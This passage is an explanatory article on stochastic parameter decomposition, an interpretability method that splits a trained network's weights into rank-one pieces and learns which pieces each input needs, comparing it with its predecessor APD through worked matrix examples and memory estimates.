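# Stochastic parameter decomposition: finding a neural network's mechanisms by learning which weights each input needs

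## Splitting a trained network's weights into mechanisms

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits a trained neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, into many small pieces and learns which pieces the network needs for each input. The hope is that each piece, or each small group of pieces, will be a mechanism, a part of the network that does one identifiable job. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced the method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025). It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers.

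### A network small enough to run by hand

A neural network represents information as lists of numbers called activation vectors. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a grid of weights, called the weight matrix, and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function. A common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Running an input through all the layers is called a forward pass.

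Take a network whose first layer has the weight matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

followed by a ReLU, and whose last layer adds twice the first number to five times the second. For the input (3, 1), the top row gives 1·3 − 2·1 = 1 and the bottom row gives −1·3 + 1·1 = −2. The ReLU turns (1, −2) into (1, 0), and the output is 2. For the input (1, 3), the same steps give (−5, 2), then (0, 2), then an output of 10.

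We can delete the bottom row by multiplying it by zero, which researchers call ablation. They can also partially ablate a part by multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1. Deleting the row doesn't change the output on (3, 1), because the ReLU discards the bottom row's result anyway. On (1, 3), the output drops from 10 to 0. The network therefore needs the bottom row for (1, 3) but not for (3, 1), and SPD relies on differences of this kind.

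### Why not use the parts a network already has?

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the object into simpler parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. They write that success would let people monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit a model's weights to change its behaviour, and predict what it will do in untested situations.

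A network is already divided into layers and neurons (each row of $W$ above feeds one neuron), and language models also have attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. But these parts often seem to do several unrelated jobs. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually call such neurons polysemantic.

For some years the leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is roughly a meaningful property of the input, such as "contains a car". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in very small networks that had to compress five features into a two-dimensional layer and then recover them. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular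 directions. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

Trigonometry shows why the pentagon works. Suppose the five directions have length 1 and only the first feature is on. Its strength is 1 measured along its own direction, about 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions, and about −0.81 along the other two. The readings along the other four directions are called interference. The ReLU removes the negative ones, and subtracting a small constant beforehand removes the 0.31s, though this also shrinks the true value, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. If two non-neighbouring features are on together, each has a reading of only about 0.19, and the filter removes both. This does little harm when features are sparse, meaning rarely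 on, because two are then rarely on together.

Researchers now disagree about how much of this goes on in large networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what to generalize from their toy models. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the classic evidence from image models and that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass of a language model, and its loss, the measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They still count some neurons as polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.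 These findings weaken one motive for SPD, but the method doesn't depend on how the dispute is resolved. It can split a matrix into more pieces than the matrix has dimensions but doesn't have to, and its criteria allow single neurons to be the right pieces.

### From activations to weights

Most of the field responded to polysemantic neurons with sparse dictionary methods, which split activations into parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network with a very wide middle. It is trained to copy an activation vector while keeping nearly all of its middle units, called latents, at zero, so that each latent comes to represent one direction. A transcoder has the same shape but predicts a layer's output from that layer's input. These methods have found many readable features, but researchers have criticized both. The copies lose information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case where inserting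 a 16-million-latent dictionary into GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Larger dictionaries also tend to have narrower latents, which is called feature splitting. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate latents for commas and question marks with none for punctuation in general. Not everyone considers splitting a fault, but it makes it hard to say that a dictionary has found *the* parts of a network. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) showed that the latents of a large dictionary often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller one.

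The most relevant complaint here is that activations are what a network's mechanisms act on and produce, not the mechanisms themselves. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a summary of SPD by the interpretability company that published it, compares studying activations to studying a program through its runtime variables without opening the source code, which in this analogy is the weights.

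The first step in splitting a network's weights is to list them all as one vector. The small network above has six weights, so its vector is (1, −2, −1, 1, 2, 5), in a six-dimensional space called parameter space. Linear parameter decomposition writes this vector as a sum of other vectors with the same number of entries, called parameter components. Each component is a candidate for one mechanism. The network being studied is called the target model, and its weights stay fixed throughout.

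Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argued in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that it is natural to look for a network's mechanisms in parameter space, because training builds the network's abilities by adjusting its parameter vector. A parameter component can also span many neurons and several layers. In their example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue may be scattered across the network, but together they form one vector. Removing that vector should change the output when the network uses the fact and leave the output unchanged when it doesn't.

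### Three criteria, and why a correct sum isn't enough

Braun and colleagues ask three things of a decomposition:

- **Faithfulness:** the components sum to the target model's weights.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few components as possible to reproduce its behaviour on any one input from its training data.
- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little computational machinery as possible, which in practice means few layers and low rank.

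The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can write to. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, measures how well the input vector matches one fixed direction and writes the result along another.

Faithfulness to the weights is stricter than matching the network's behaviour, since two networks with different weights can behave identically. But it leaves the choice of pieces almost wholly open. For every number $t$,

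$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\t&-2t\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-1-t&1+2t\end{pmatrix}$$

Varying $t$ alone gives infinitely many ways to split the matrix from the hand-sized network, all perfectly faithful. Both pieces have rank one for every $t$, so we can't use simplicity to choose between these splits either.

By minimality, $t=0$ is the better split, because each input needs only one piece. The pieces are then just the two rows. The first alone gives the correct output of 2 on the input (3, 1), and the second alone gives the correct 10 on (1, 3). With $t=1$, each input needs both pieces. On (3, 1), the first alone gives 7 and the second alone gives 0; on (1, 3), they give 0 and 35.

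Two inputs are too few to identify the right pieces, though. With $t=-0.4$, the first piece alone happens to give the correct output on both, so the second seems unnecessary. But on a third input, (0, 1), the correct output is 5, while the first piece gives 4 and the second gives 1, so both are needed. With $t=0$, the second row alone is still enough. The pieces that minimality selects therefore depend on the data, and sparse or unrepresentative data can lead to the wrong ones.

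The simplicity criterion rules out another trivial solution, which is to keep the whole network as one component. The sum is then exact and every input needs only one component, but the decomposition explains nothing. Making every weight its own component is faithful and very simple but fails minimality, because a typical input would need a large share of them. The criteria can conflict, so in practice a method turns them into penalties and looks for the best compromise.

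These researchers call whatever meets the three criteria the network's mechanisms, which is partly a definition and partly an assumption that real networks have such parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. It adds a fourth criterion, mechanistic faithfulness, which requires that any set of components containing the important ones reproduce the output, regardless of which unimportant ones it also contains.

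### APD, SPD and tests with an answer key

Braun and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. For each input, APD uses gradients (how fast the output changes as the weights change) to estimate how much each component contributes. It keeps a preset number of the top-scoring components and trains their sum to reproduce the target model's output. Two further penalties push the components to add up to the target weights and to have low rank. APD recovered the expected parts in three toy models, but it needed a lot of computation and was very sensitive to its settings. SPD replaced it five months later. Three of APD's five authors wrote the SPD paper, doing much of the work at Apollo before publishing it from Goodfire. The 2026 successor, adversarial parameter decomposition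 (VPD), comes from an overlapping team and adds ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

A toy model with known mechanisms is a small network whose task is simple enough that a person can work out the correct decomposition in advance. Such models matter because a decomposition method always returns some answer, and nobody knows the correct one for a language model. The standard case is a network that represents five features in two dimensions. Its first weight matrix has five columns, one per feature. If only the third feature is on, the other four columns multiply zeros and could be missing. The network uses the transpose of the same matrix to recover the features, and there the ReLU removes most of the interference. The expected answer is therefore five rank-one pieces, each holding one column. Singular value decomposition, the textbook way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces,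 fails this test because it returns at most two pieces for a matrix of rank two.

For one matrix in another toy model, Bushnaq and colleagues say they were unsure beforehand which of two answers was right. APD had given one and SPD gave the other. They chose SPD's answer partly because its pieces reproduced the original computation more cleanly. That is a reasonable argument, but it is weaker evidence than agreement with an answer fixed in advance.

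### SPD in outline

SPD starts by assigning each weight matrix many random rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. It also trains a predictor that estimates, for each input, how far each subcomponent can shrink without changing the network's output. SPD then shrinks every subcomponent by a random amount within its estimated limit, runs the network, and compares the result with the target model's output. Training adjusts both the subcomponents and the predictor to reduce any difference. One penalty favors higher limits, and another keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. Goodfire likens the procedure to Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it.

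The method is called "stochastic" because these amounts are random. There are too many combinations of removals to try them all, so SPD samples them during training. Training produces a set of subcomponents, each confined to one matrix, and a predictor that marks which of them a given input needs. Subcomponents that work together must still be grouped into whole mechanisms. In the toy models, the groups were obvious enough to find without an algorithm.

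## Why gradient attributions and a fixed number of active parts were dropped

APD and SPD have the same aim but differ in how they decide which pieces an input needs. The SPD paper attributes much of APD's fragility to its use of gradient scores and a preset number of active pieces.

### One APD training step

APD starts with $C$ random parameter components $P_1,\dots,P_C$. A training step takes a batch of inputs, 2,048 of them in most of the experiments that Braun and colleagues ran, and scores every component on every input $x$:

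$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial f_o(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the target model's $i$-th weight, $f_o$ is its $o$-th output and $d$ is the number of outputs. Multiplying each derivative by the component's entry for that weight and adding over all weights estimates how much the output would change without the component. The attribution is the root mean square of these estimates over the outputs. All components share the same derivatives, which saves computation, but each output needs its own backward pass (the calculation that produces derivatives).

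APD then pools the scores from the whole batch and keeps the highest, where $k$ sets the average number of components kept per input. With $k=1.28$ and 2,048 inputs, APD keeps the top 2,621 scores, so one input may get three components and another none.

For each input, APD runs a second forward pass with the sum of the selected components as the network's weights. The minimality loss is the difference between this pass's output and the target model's, and training adjusts the selected components to reduce it. In some experiments the loss also compares activations inside the network, because a different computation could produce the same outputs.

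The last ingredient is simplicity. Rank changes in whole steps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly, and APD penalizes singular values instead. These are the sizes of the rank-one pieces that singular value decomposition returns, and the rank is the number of them that aren't zero. APD raises each singular value $\lambda$ of the selected components to a power $p$ (0.9 or 1 in most of the experiments) and adds up the results. The full loss is

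$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}$$

where the faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the target weights and the sum of all the components.

### Why a gradient is only a first-order estimate

A gradient is the slope at the current weights. Multiplying it by the size of a component gives the true effect of removing that component only if the slope stays constant as the component shrinks to zero. The product is a first-order estimate, which means it ignores curvature.

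The small network from the previous section shows gradient attribution both working and failing. On the input (3, 1), the network outputs 2. If the components are the two matrix rows, (1, −2) and (−1, 1), the derivatives of the output are (6, 2) for the top row and zero for the bottom one. The scores are 6·1 + 2·(−2) = 2 for the top row and 0 for the bottom one, exactly the amounts by which removing each row would change the output.

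In the split with $t=1$, the first piece has (1, −2) in both rows and the second has (0, 0) and (−2, 3). The scores are again 2 and 0. But the first piece alone gives 7 instead of 2, because removing the second piece raises the bottom row's result from −2 to 1, so the ReLU no longer sets it to zero. The gradient doesn't reflect this change because the ReLU is flat below zero.

A function can also be flat because it has reached a ceiling, which is called saturation. Suppose $y=\min(1,\,p_1+p_2)$ with $p_1=3$ and $p_2=1$. The sum is 4, above the cap of 1, so small changes to either part don't affect $y$, and both gradients are zero. Yet removing both parts takes $y$ from 1 to 0. Removing only one leaves $y$ at 1, because the other is enough to reach the cap. A method that ablates parts one at a time therefore also gets this case wrong, even though it doesn't use gradients.

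Such an error could cause APD to train the wrong part. For example, with a third part $p_3=0.01$, the output becomes $y=\min(1,\,p_1+p_2)+p_3$, and the scores are 0, 0 and 0.01. With $k=1$, APD keeps only $p_3$, and the second pass outputs 0.01 instead of 1.01. Training then enlarges $p_3$, even though it contributed almost nothing to the original output.

Attention is the standard real example. An attention head scores positions in a text, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If two positions score 10 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.99995. The slope of that weight with respect to the first score is about 0.000045, so the gradient estimate for lowering the score from 10 to 0 is a drop of about 0.00045. The actual drop is about 0.5, more than a thousand times larger. Sharkey, an author of both APD and SPD, gave saturated attention as the classic example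 in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025), and said that gradient attributions would have many predictable problems of this sort.

Researchers had already measured these errors in a related setting. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a network with the activation from another run and records the change in output. Attribution patching estimates that change from gradients, which takes far less compute when there are many activations to test. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared the two and found a fairly weak correlation ($R^2=0.27$), with estimates about twice as large as the true effects. In one case examined closely, the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its replacement, so a linear estimate from the starting point was too large. The estimates were still useful for finding which connections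 matter for a task.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found many cases where gradients gave low ranks to parts with large effects, especially the queries and keys from which attention computes its scores. They instead calculated the actual change in the attention weights and used gradients only for what happens afterwards, which removed many of these errors.

Gradient attributions can still be wrong, but the size of the error varies a lot. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) cites work that still lists this error as an open problem. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.946 between estimated and true effects in one robot-control model. In another model, one type of change to the input had a strongly positive estimated effect but a negative true effect.

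Integrated gradients, an older technique, offered a less drastic remedy than SPD's. They average the slope along the whole path from "removed" to "fully present". In the two-part saturation example, the slope is 1 for the first quarter of the path and 0 after that, so the scores are 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to the true change of 1. Braun and colleagues suggested two options, integrated gradients and learning a mask for each component, and SPD uses the second.

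### Four explanations for APD's fragility

Bushnaq and colleagues hypothesize that SPD is more robust than APD for four reasons.

**Nobody knows $k$ in advance.** The number of mechanisms an input needs is one of the things a decomposition is supposed to find. Sharkey told AXRP that the team had searched for values of $k$ that produced the known answer, which is impossible when the answer is unknown. The values they settled on also don't follow an obvious rule. In the toy model with five features, $k$ was 0.211, and an average of 0.25 features were on per input. In the one with 40 features, $k$ was 1 and the average was 2. In a third model, which computes a simple function of each of 100 features using only 50 neurons, $k$ was 1.28 and the average was 1.

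Braun and colleagues report problems at both settings in that third model. At 1.28, APD usually had to select more components than there were active features, and it split the computation for some features across several components. At 1, more components each handled two whole features.

The SPD paper also attributes APD's answer on this model's output matrix, where the two methods disagreed, to $k$. According to SPD, the whole matrix is one mechanism that every feature uses. At least one feature is on in 63% of inputs, so inputs would need an average of 0.63 components for that mechanism and one for active features, or 1.63 in total. A $k$ of 1.28 is too small to allow this answer, so the paper's explanation looks justified.

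**APD's second pass trains only the selected components.** The faithfulness loss still updates the others, but it doesn't depend on the input, so it can't correct APD for leaving out a component that the input needed. A tiny change in scores can also switch a component from absent to fully present, which tends to make training unstable. In SPD, almost every subcomponent is at least partly present in every run, so gradients can reach it.

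**The simplicity penalty shrinks the weights.** Take a component with one singular value $\lambda$ whose correct value is 1. With $p=1$, and ignoring the minimality loss, the total loss is $(1-\lambda)^2+\alpha\lambda$, which is lowest at $\lambda=1-\alpha/2$. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the component ends up 10% too small. Faithfulness then requires other components to supply the missing tenth, so they take on parts of a mechanism they shouldn't represent. APD's components did come out too small in the toy models, though in the 100-feature model Braun and colleagues attributed much of the shrinkage to the surplus selections. SPD avoids this problem because its pieces have rank one from the start and its sparsity penalty applies to the predicted importances instead of the weights.

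Wrong attributions train the wrong components, as happened to $p_3$ above. Random errors might average out over many steps, but systematic ones push the components in the same wrong direction each time. Bushnaq and colleagues expect learned importances to be much more accurate than gradient scores, and probably more accurate than integrated gradients.

### Does any experiment isolate the attributions?

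SPD made all of these changes together. It also replaced APD's single test, which removes every unselected component at once, with random partial ablations. Its better results therefore show that the combined changes work, but not how much of the improvement came from dropping gradient attributions.

The closest thing to a direct test is an exchange in the discussion under Apollo Research's announcement of APD. A reader asked whether the team had compared the gradient scores with real ablations. The reply was that they had tried ablating components one by one in earlier versions and "didn't notice much of a difference". This is evidence against the fourth explanation, but it isn't strong, because the report is informal and mostly about one small network whose weights the team had written by hand. Ablating components one by one can also miss a part's importance when another part can stand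 in for it, just as gradients can.

The toy models also give us reason to doubt that attribution errors caused most of the trouble. They contain no attention, so the best-documented failure, a saturated softmax, can't have occurred in them. Errors from the flat side of a ReLU could have occurred, as the $t=1$ split shows, but nobody seems to have measured how often they did.

An outside experiment comes close to separating the problems caused by gradient attributions from those caused by the simplicity penalty. *Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps* applied APD to a network that simply copies its input. Its output is linear in its weights, so the gradient attributions are exact. APD still behaved badly when the minimality loss had a low weight. It spread the map thinly over all the components, each small enough to incur little simplicity penalty even though none had low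 rank. Dividing out each component's size before applying the penalty produced visibly low-rank components, although the selected ones still reproduced the output poorly. At least some of APD's problems therefore came from the simplicity penalty and would have remained with perfect attributions.

Braun and colleagues' variations also suggest that rank matters. When they forced each component to have rank one in every layer of a two-layer model and kept top-k selection, components could no longer absorb two features, and the spreading of one feature over several components almost disappeared. Apollo Research likewise noted that restricting rank tended to make APD more stable. SPD's rank-one pieces may therefore explain much of the improvement that its authors attribute to the other changes.

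One result favors the attribution explanation. Before settling on top-k, the APD team tried a version without $k$ that penalized the attributions directly. This version avoids the first two problems on the list but still uses gradients. It worked less well than top-k, and the team didn't know why.

The evidence on $k$ is also mixed. Bushnaq and colleagues call it "hyper-sensitive", but the APD paper says that the coefficients of the loss terms had a significant influence on the results and $k$ a lesser one. Sharkey said it was hard to tell which setting mattered most because there were so many to get right. A later method, described by Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) in *Weights Read and Write Features*, does well with a fixed average number of active parts. It uses a trained encoder to choose an average of 32 components per token (a word or piece of a word), out of 36,864 for a single matrix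 in the language model Qwen-3-8B. On a matrix from a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, a language-model judge had to identify which of five text examples came from a different component. It was right 62% of the time with their components and 20%, no better than guessing, with those of VPD, SPD's successor. Cao and colleagues also trained each matrix's components to reproduce that matrix's own output, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection either. But it does show that fixing the average number of active parts can work when the selection is learned.

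The argument against gradient attributions is stronger as a prediction about transformers, where saturated attention is a known problem, than as an explanation of the failures in the toy models. At least as much evidence suggests that those failures came from the simplicity penalty and from allowing high-rank components.

### What remains to be tuned in SPD

SPD still requires choosing the number of subcomponents per matrix, the size of the predictor networks, the learning rate, the number of random masks per step, the weights of the loss terms, and the exponent in the penalty on causal importances. Many of these needed little tuning. One mask per step was enough, and in every toy model Bushnaq and colleagues kept a weight of 1 for both reconstruction losses, which compare the ablated network's output with the target model's.

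The importance coefficient, $\beta_3$, replaces $k$ and sets how heavily training penalizes causal importances above zero. The paper argues that $\beta_3$ needs less exact tuning than $k$. In the ideal case, unneeded pieces have exactly no effect on the output, and training is free of noise and rounding error. Removing those pieces then only lowers the penalty, so any $\beta_3$ above zero, however small, should be enough to make the desired decomposition the best one. Even in this case, too high a $k$ leaves spare places to fill, and too low a $k$ forces components to merge.

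In real networks, features in superposition interfere with each other, so even unneeded pieces have small effects, and $\beta_3$ can therefore be too low or too high. In the 100-feature model, setting it too low made several subcomponents important for the same feature, while setting it too high pushed importances far below 1 and made the reconstruction worse.

Some of these symptoms are visible without knowing the right answer. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* suggests checking that the decomposed network performs almost as well as the original and that at least some importances reach 1 on most inputs. It also proposes planting a known mechanism, such as a layer that copies its input, to see whether SPD recovers it as a single part.

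$\beta_3$ still has to be tuned for each model, even if it is more forgiving than $k$. The values used for the toy models run from 0.003 down to 0.000005, a 600-fold range, although the exponent in the penalty also differed between some of the models. Results on the deeper toy models still varied with the random starting point. Neither paper measures how often training succeeds across a range of $k$ and a range of $\beta_3$, so the comparison is based only on the ideal-case argument and the researchers' experience of tuning both. In VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the approach of training a network to predict causal importances and penalizing high values, with no preset number of active parts.

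## Rank-one subcomponents and what they save in memory

An APD component has an entry for every weight in the target model, so each one can take as much memory as the whole network. SPD's subcomponents are much smaller because each is a rank-one piece of a single matrix.

### What a subcomponent reads and writes

A subcomponent is the product of a column vector $U_c$ and a row vector $V_c^\top$. Here is one for a matrix that takes in three numbers and puts out two:

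$$U_cV_c^\top=\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&-2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the incoming activation vector is $a=(3,5,1)$. The subcomponent first computes its inner activation, $V_c^\top a$ = 1·3 + 0·5 − 1·1 = 2. It then multiplies $U_c$ by 2 and outputs (4, −2). For the input (1, 5, 1), the inner activation is 0, so the output is zero. The inner activation is always the first entry minus the third, so the second entry has no effect, and the output is always a multiple of (2, −1). A mask of 0.5 would halve the output.

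The inner activation isn't meaningful on its own. Doubling $U_c$ and halving $V_c$ leaves the matrix unchanged but halves the inner activation, and flipping the signs of both vectors reverses the activation's sign. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore multiply the inner activation by the length of $U_c$ when they compare subcomponents in their 2026 work on VPD. In the example this gives about 4.47, the length of the output (4, −2). The sign remains arbitrary, but a subcomponent may do different jobs on inputs that give its inner activation opposite signs.

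### Making the pieces add up

SPD keeps APD's faithfulness loss, with subcomponents in place of full components:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{i,j}\Big(W^l_{i,j}-\sum_{c=1}^{C}U^l_{i,c}V^l_{c,j}\Big)^2$$

Here $W^l$ is the $l$-th of the network's $L$ weight matrices, $C$ is the number of subcomponents per matrix, and $N$ is the total number of weights. For example, take the matrix

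$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and give each column its own subcomponent. If the third one has learned (1, 0.9) instead of (1, 1), one of the six entries is off by 0.1, and the loss is 0.01/6, or about 0.0017.

In practice, training doesn't bring this loss to exactly zero. VPD deals with the remainder by adding a delta component to each matrix, which Bushnaq and colleagues define as whatever the subcomponents fail to sum to:

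$$\Delta^l=W^l-\sum_c U^l_c (V^l_c)^\top$$

In the example, $\Delta$ is zero except for 0.1 in the bottom right corner. Including $\Delta$ makes the total exact by definition. But $\Delta$ can have any rank, so a complicated mechanism could end up inside it without being decomposed.

VPD has two safeguards against this. It fixes the causal importance of every delta component at zero, so training penalizes the decomposition if removing any part of $\Delta$ changes the output. It also penalizes the size of $\Delta$, using the same formula as SPD's faithfulness loss. For the language model, the researchers trained the subcomponents on this penalty alone for 400 steps before the main training. Afterwards, removing the delta components while keeping every subcomponent raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.72. The original model had reached 2.72 after about 82% of its training computation,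 so the effect of removing $\Delta$ is small but not entirely negligible.

### How this differs from singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition needs no training. For the matrix above it gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&1\\0.5&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5&0\\-0.5&0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first piece writes along (1, 1) and the second along (1, −1), which are perpendicular. The directions they read, (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0), are perpendicular too. Singular value decomposition always requires perpendicular read and write directions, so it gives only two pieces here.

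Now suppose that only one of the three inputs is on at a time. When the first is on, the correct output is (1, 0). The two pieces write (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), so the network needs both. The second input also needs both pieces, while the third needs only one. If each column is its own subcomponent, every input needs just one. No set of two pieces could achieve this, because each piece writes along a single line and the three correct outputs lie along three different lines. Minimality therefore favors three pieces for a matrix of rank two.

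Singular value decomposition also does not take the rest of the network into account. If the later layers discarded the second output number, the decomposition would still return the same two pieces. SPD evaluates pieces by their effect on the network's final output, so it should find that no input needs the second column's piece.

### Can a matrix have more pieces than dimensions?

The number of pieces, three, is greater than the rank of this matrix but equal to its larger dimension. In the LessWrong discussion of SPD, a reader argued that the method could never produce more pieces than the larger dimension, so it couldn't work out what a layer with 200 neurons was doing if the layer handled 500 concepts at once.

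Bushnaq and colleagues replied that SPD can exceed that number, but they acknowledged that none of the toy models in the paper showed this directly. They cited a matrix from a tiny language model, which SPD had split into far more live subcomponents than the matrix's larger dimension. They called this result very preliminary and advised against relying on it much.

A matrix can be written as a sum of any number of rank-one pieces above its rank, since any rank-one piece can be split into two halves. Extra pieces help only if they let each input use fewer of them, which depends on what the network does with the result. Suppose a network represents three features in two dimensions, along unit directions $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ that are 120 degrees apart, and a matrix copies its input. If we use one piece per feature, $v_cv_c^\top$, which reads and writes that feature's direction, the three pieces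 sum to 1.5 times the copying matrix. Shrinking each by a third corrects the sum, but then the first piece turns $v_1$ into only two thirds of $v_1$, and the other two have to supply the rest. Every input therefore needs all three pieces, whereas two other pieces are enough to build the copying matrix.

Extra subcomponents can help when a nonlinear function follows the matrix and the network computes something different for each feature. One example from the discussion is a layer that recognizes known pairs of adjacent tokens, with more pairs than the activation vector has dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues' first thought was that the layer's input matrix should split into one subcomponent per pair, though they hadn't worked through the details.

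They do accept a much higher ceiling: "There can't be more circuits than weights." (A circuit here is a part of the network that performs one computation.) A 50-by-1,000 matrix has 50,000 weights, so this ceiling is 50 times its larger dimension. They argue that activation space can hold more feature directions than it has dimensions, but parameter space can't hold more mechanisms than it has dimensions, because a fixed number of weights can store only limited information. A comment in the discussion of *Attribution-based parameter decomposition* concludes that requiring components to sum to the weights needn't prevent them from representing the network's structure.

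Some of the support comes from *Circuits in Superposition*, a theoretical post on how to compress many small networks into one large one. It found that the number that fit depends on their total parameter count, not their neuron count. Some of the mathematics was wrong because errors grew too much over several layers, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* changed the construction to fix this. Both posts concern networks a theorist could build, so they don't establish how trained networks are organized.

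The language model decomposed with VPD didn't come near the ceiling. Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as alive if its average causal importance is above 0.000001, and 9,972 subcomponents across 24 matrices met this standard. That is about 415 per matrix, while the smallest matrices are 768 by 768, though a few matrices could still have more live subcomponents than dimensions. Since 415 rank-one subcomponents can't add up to a matrix of rank 768, if the matrices have nearly full rank, part of their weights must lie in subcomponents that almost no input needs.

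### The memory arithmetic

In the toy model that computes functions of 100 features with 50 neurons, both APD and SPD decompose two matrices, each with 50 × 1,000 weights. A full-rank APD component spans both matrices, so it holds 100,000 numbers. An SPD subcomponent spans only one and holds 50 + 1,000 = 1,050. A mechanism that uses both matrices needs at least one subcomponent in each, or at least 2,100 numbers. Braun and colleagues used 130 components for this model, which would hold 13 million numbers at full rank. Bushnaq and colleagues used 100 subcomponents per matrix, which hold 210,000 in total.

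The gap in memory use widens as networks grow. A square matrix with $n$ rows has $n^2$ weights, but a rank-one piece of it has only $2n$ numbers. Larger networks probably also have more mechanisms, and Braun and colleagues estimated APD's worst-case memory use at roughly the square of the network's parameter count. They expected that other versions could use less memory, because theories of superposition suggest that a network can hold many mechanisms without interference only if they have low rank or occupy few layers. SPD requires its pieces to meet both restrictions.

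The language model has 67 million parameters. VPD decomposed the 28.3 million weights in the model's four layers and left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Each layer has an MLP, which contains the neurons, and four attention matrices.

| Matrix (one per layer) | Size | Subcomponents per matrix | Numbers per subcomponent | Total over four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP input | 768 × 3,072 | 3,072 | 3,840 | 47.2 million |
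| MLP output | 3,072 × 768 | 3,584 | 3,840 | 55.1 million |
| Query | 768 × 768 | 512 | 1,536 | 3.1 million |
| Key | 768 × 768 | 512 | 1,536 | 3.1 million |
| Value | 768 × 768 | 1,024 | 1,536 | 6.3 million |
| Attention output | 768 × 768 | 1,024 | 1,536 | 6.3 million |

The 38,912 subcomponents hold about 121 million numbers. If each were a full copy of the decomposed weights, they would hold about 1.1 trillion, roughly 9,000 times as many. At four bytes per number, they would take up 4.4 terabytes instead of about half a gigabyte.

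This is only an illustration, since nobody ran APD on this model. Full components can span several layers, so APD would need fewer of them than there are subcomponents. But even 1,000 full components would hold 28 billion numbers, while all 38,912 subcomponents together take about as much memory as four full components. These figures exclude the network that predicts causal importances, which here is several times larger than the target model.

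The saving also depends on mechanisms having low rank. The toy model's output matrix, which SPD treats as one mechanism, has rank 50. Its 50 subcomponents hold 52,500 numbers, slightly more than the 50,000 in the matrix.

### Grouping the pieces afterwards

The price of small pieces is that a mechanism of higher rank, or one that spans several layers, arrives in parts. Even a matrix that copies two numbers has rank two, so SPD needs two subcomponents for it. The choice of these two is largely arbitrary:

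$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Both splits are exact, and if the network always uses both pieces together, minimality doesn't favor either split. Someone who interpreted one piece alone could easily be misled. The hard part of grouping subcomponents is deciding which ones belong together. Each is a vector in parameter space with zeros for every matrix except its own, so combining them into a full parameter component only requires adding them.

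For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a clustering algorithm based on minimum description length, the principle that the best description of some data is the shortest. Braun and colleagues had already noted that two pieces that always act together are cheaper to describe as one component, because one label then identifies both. The algorithm looks for the grouping with the lowest cost

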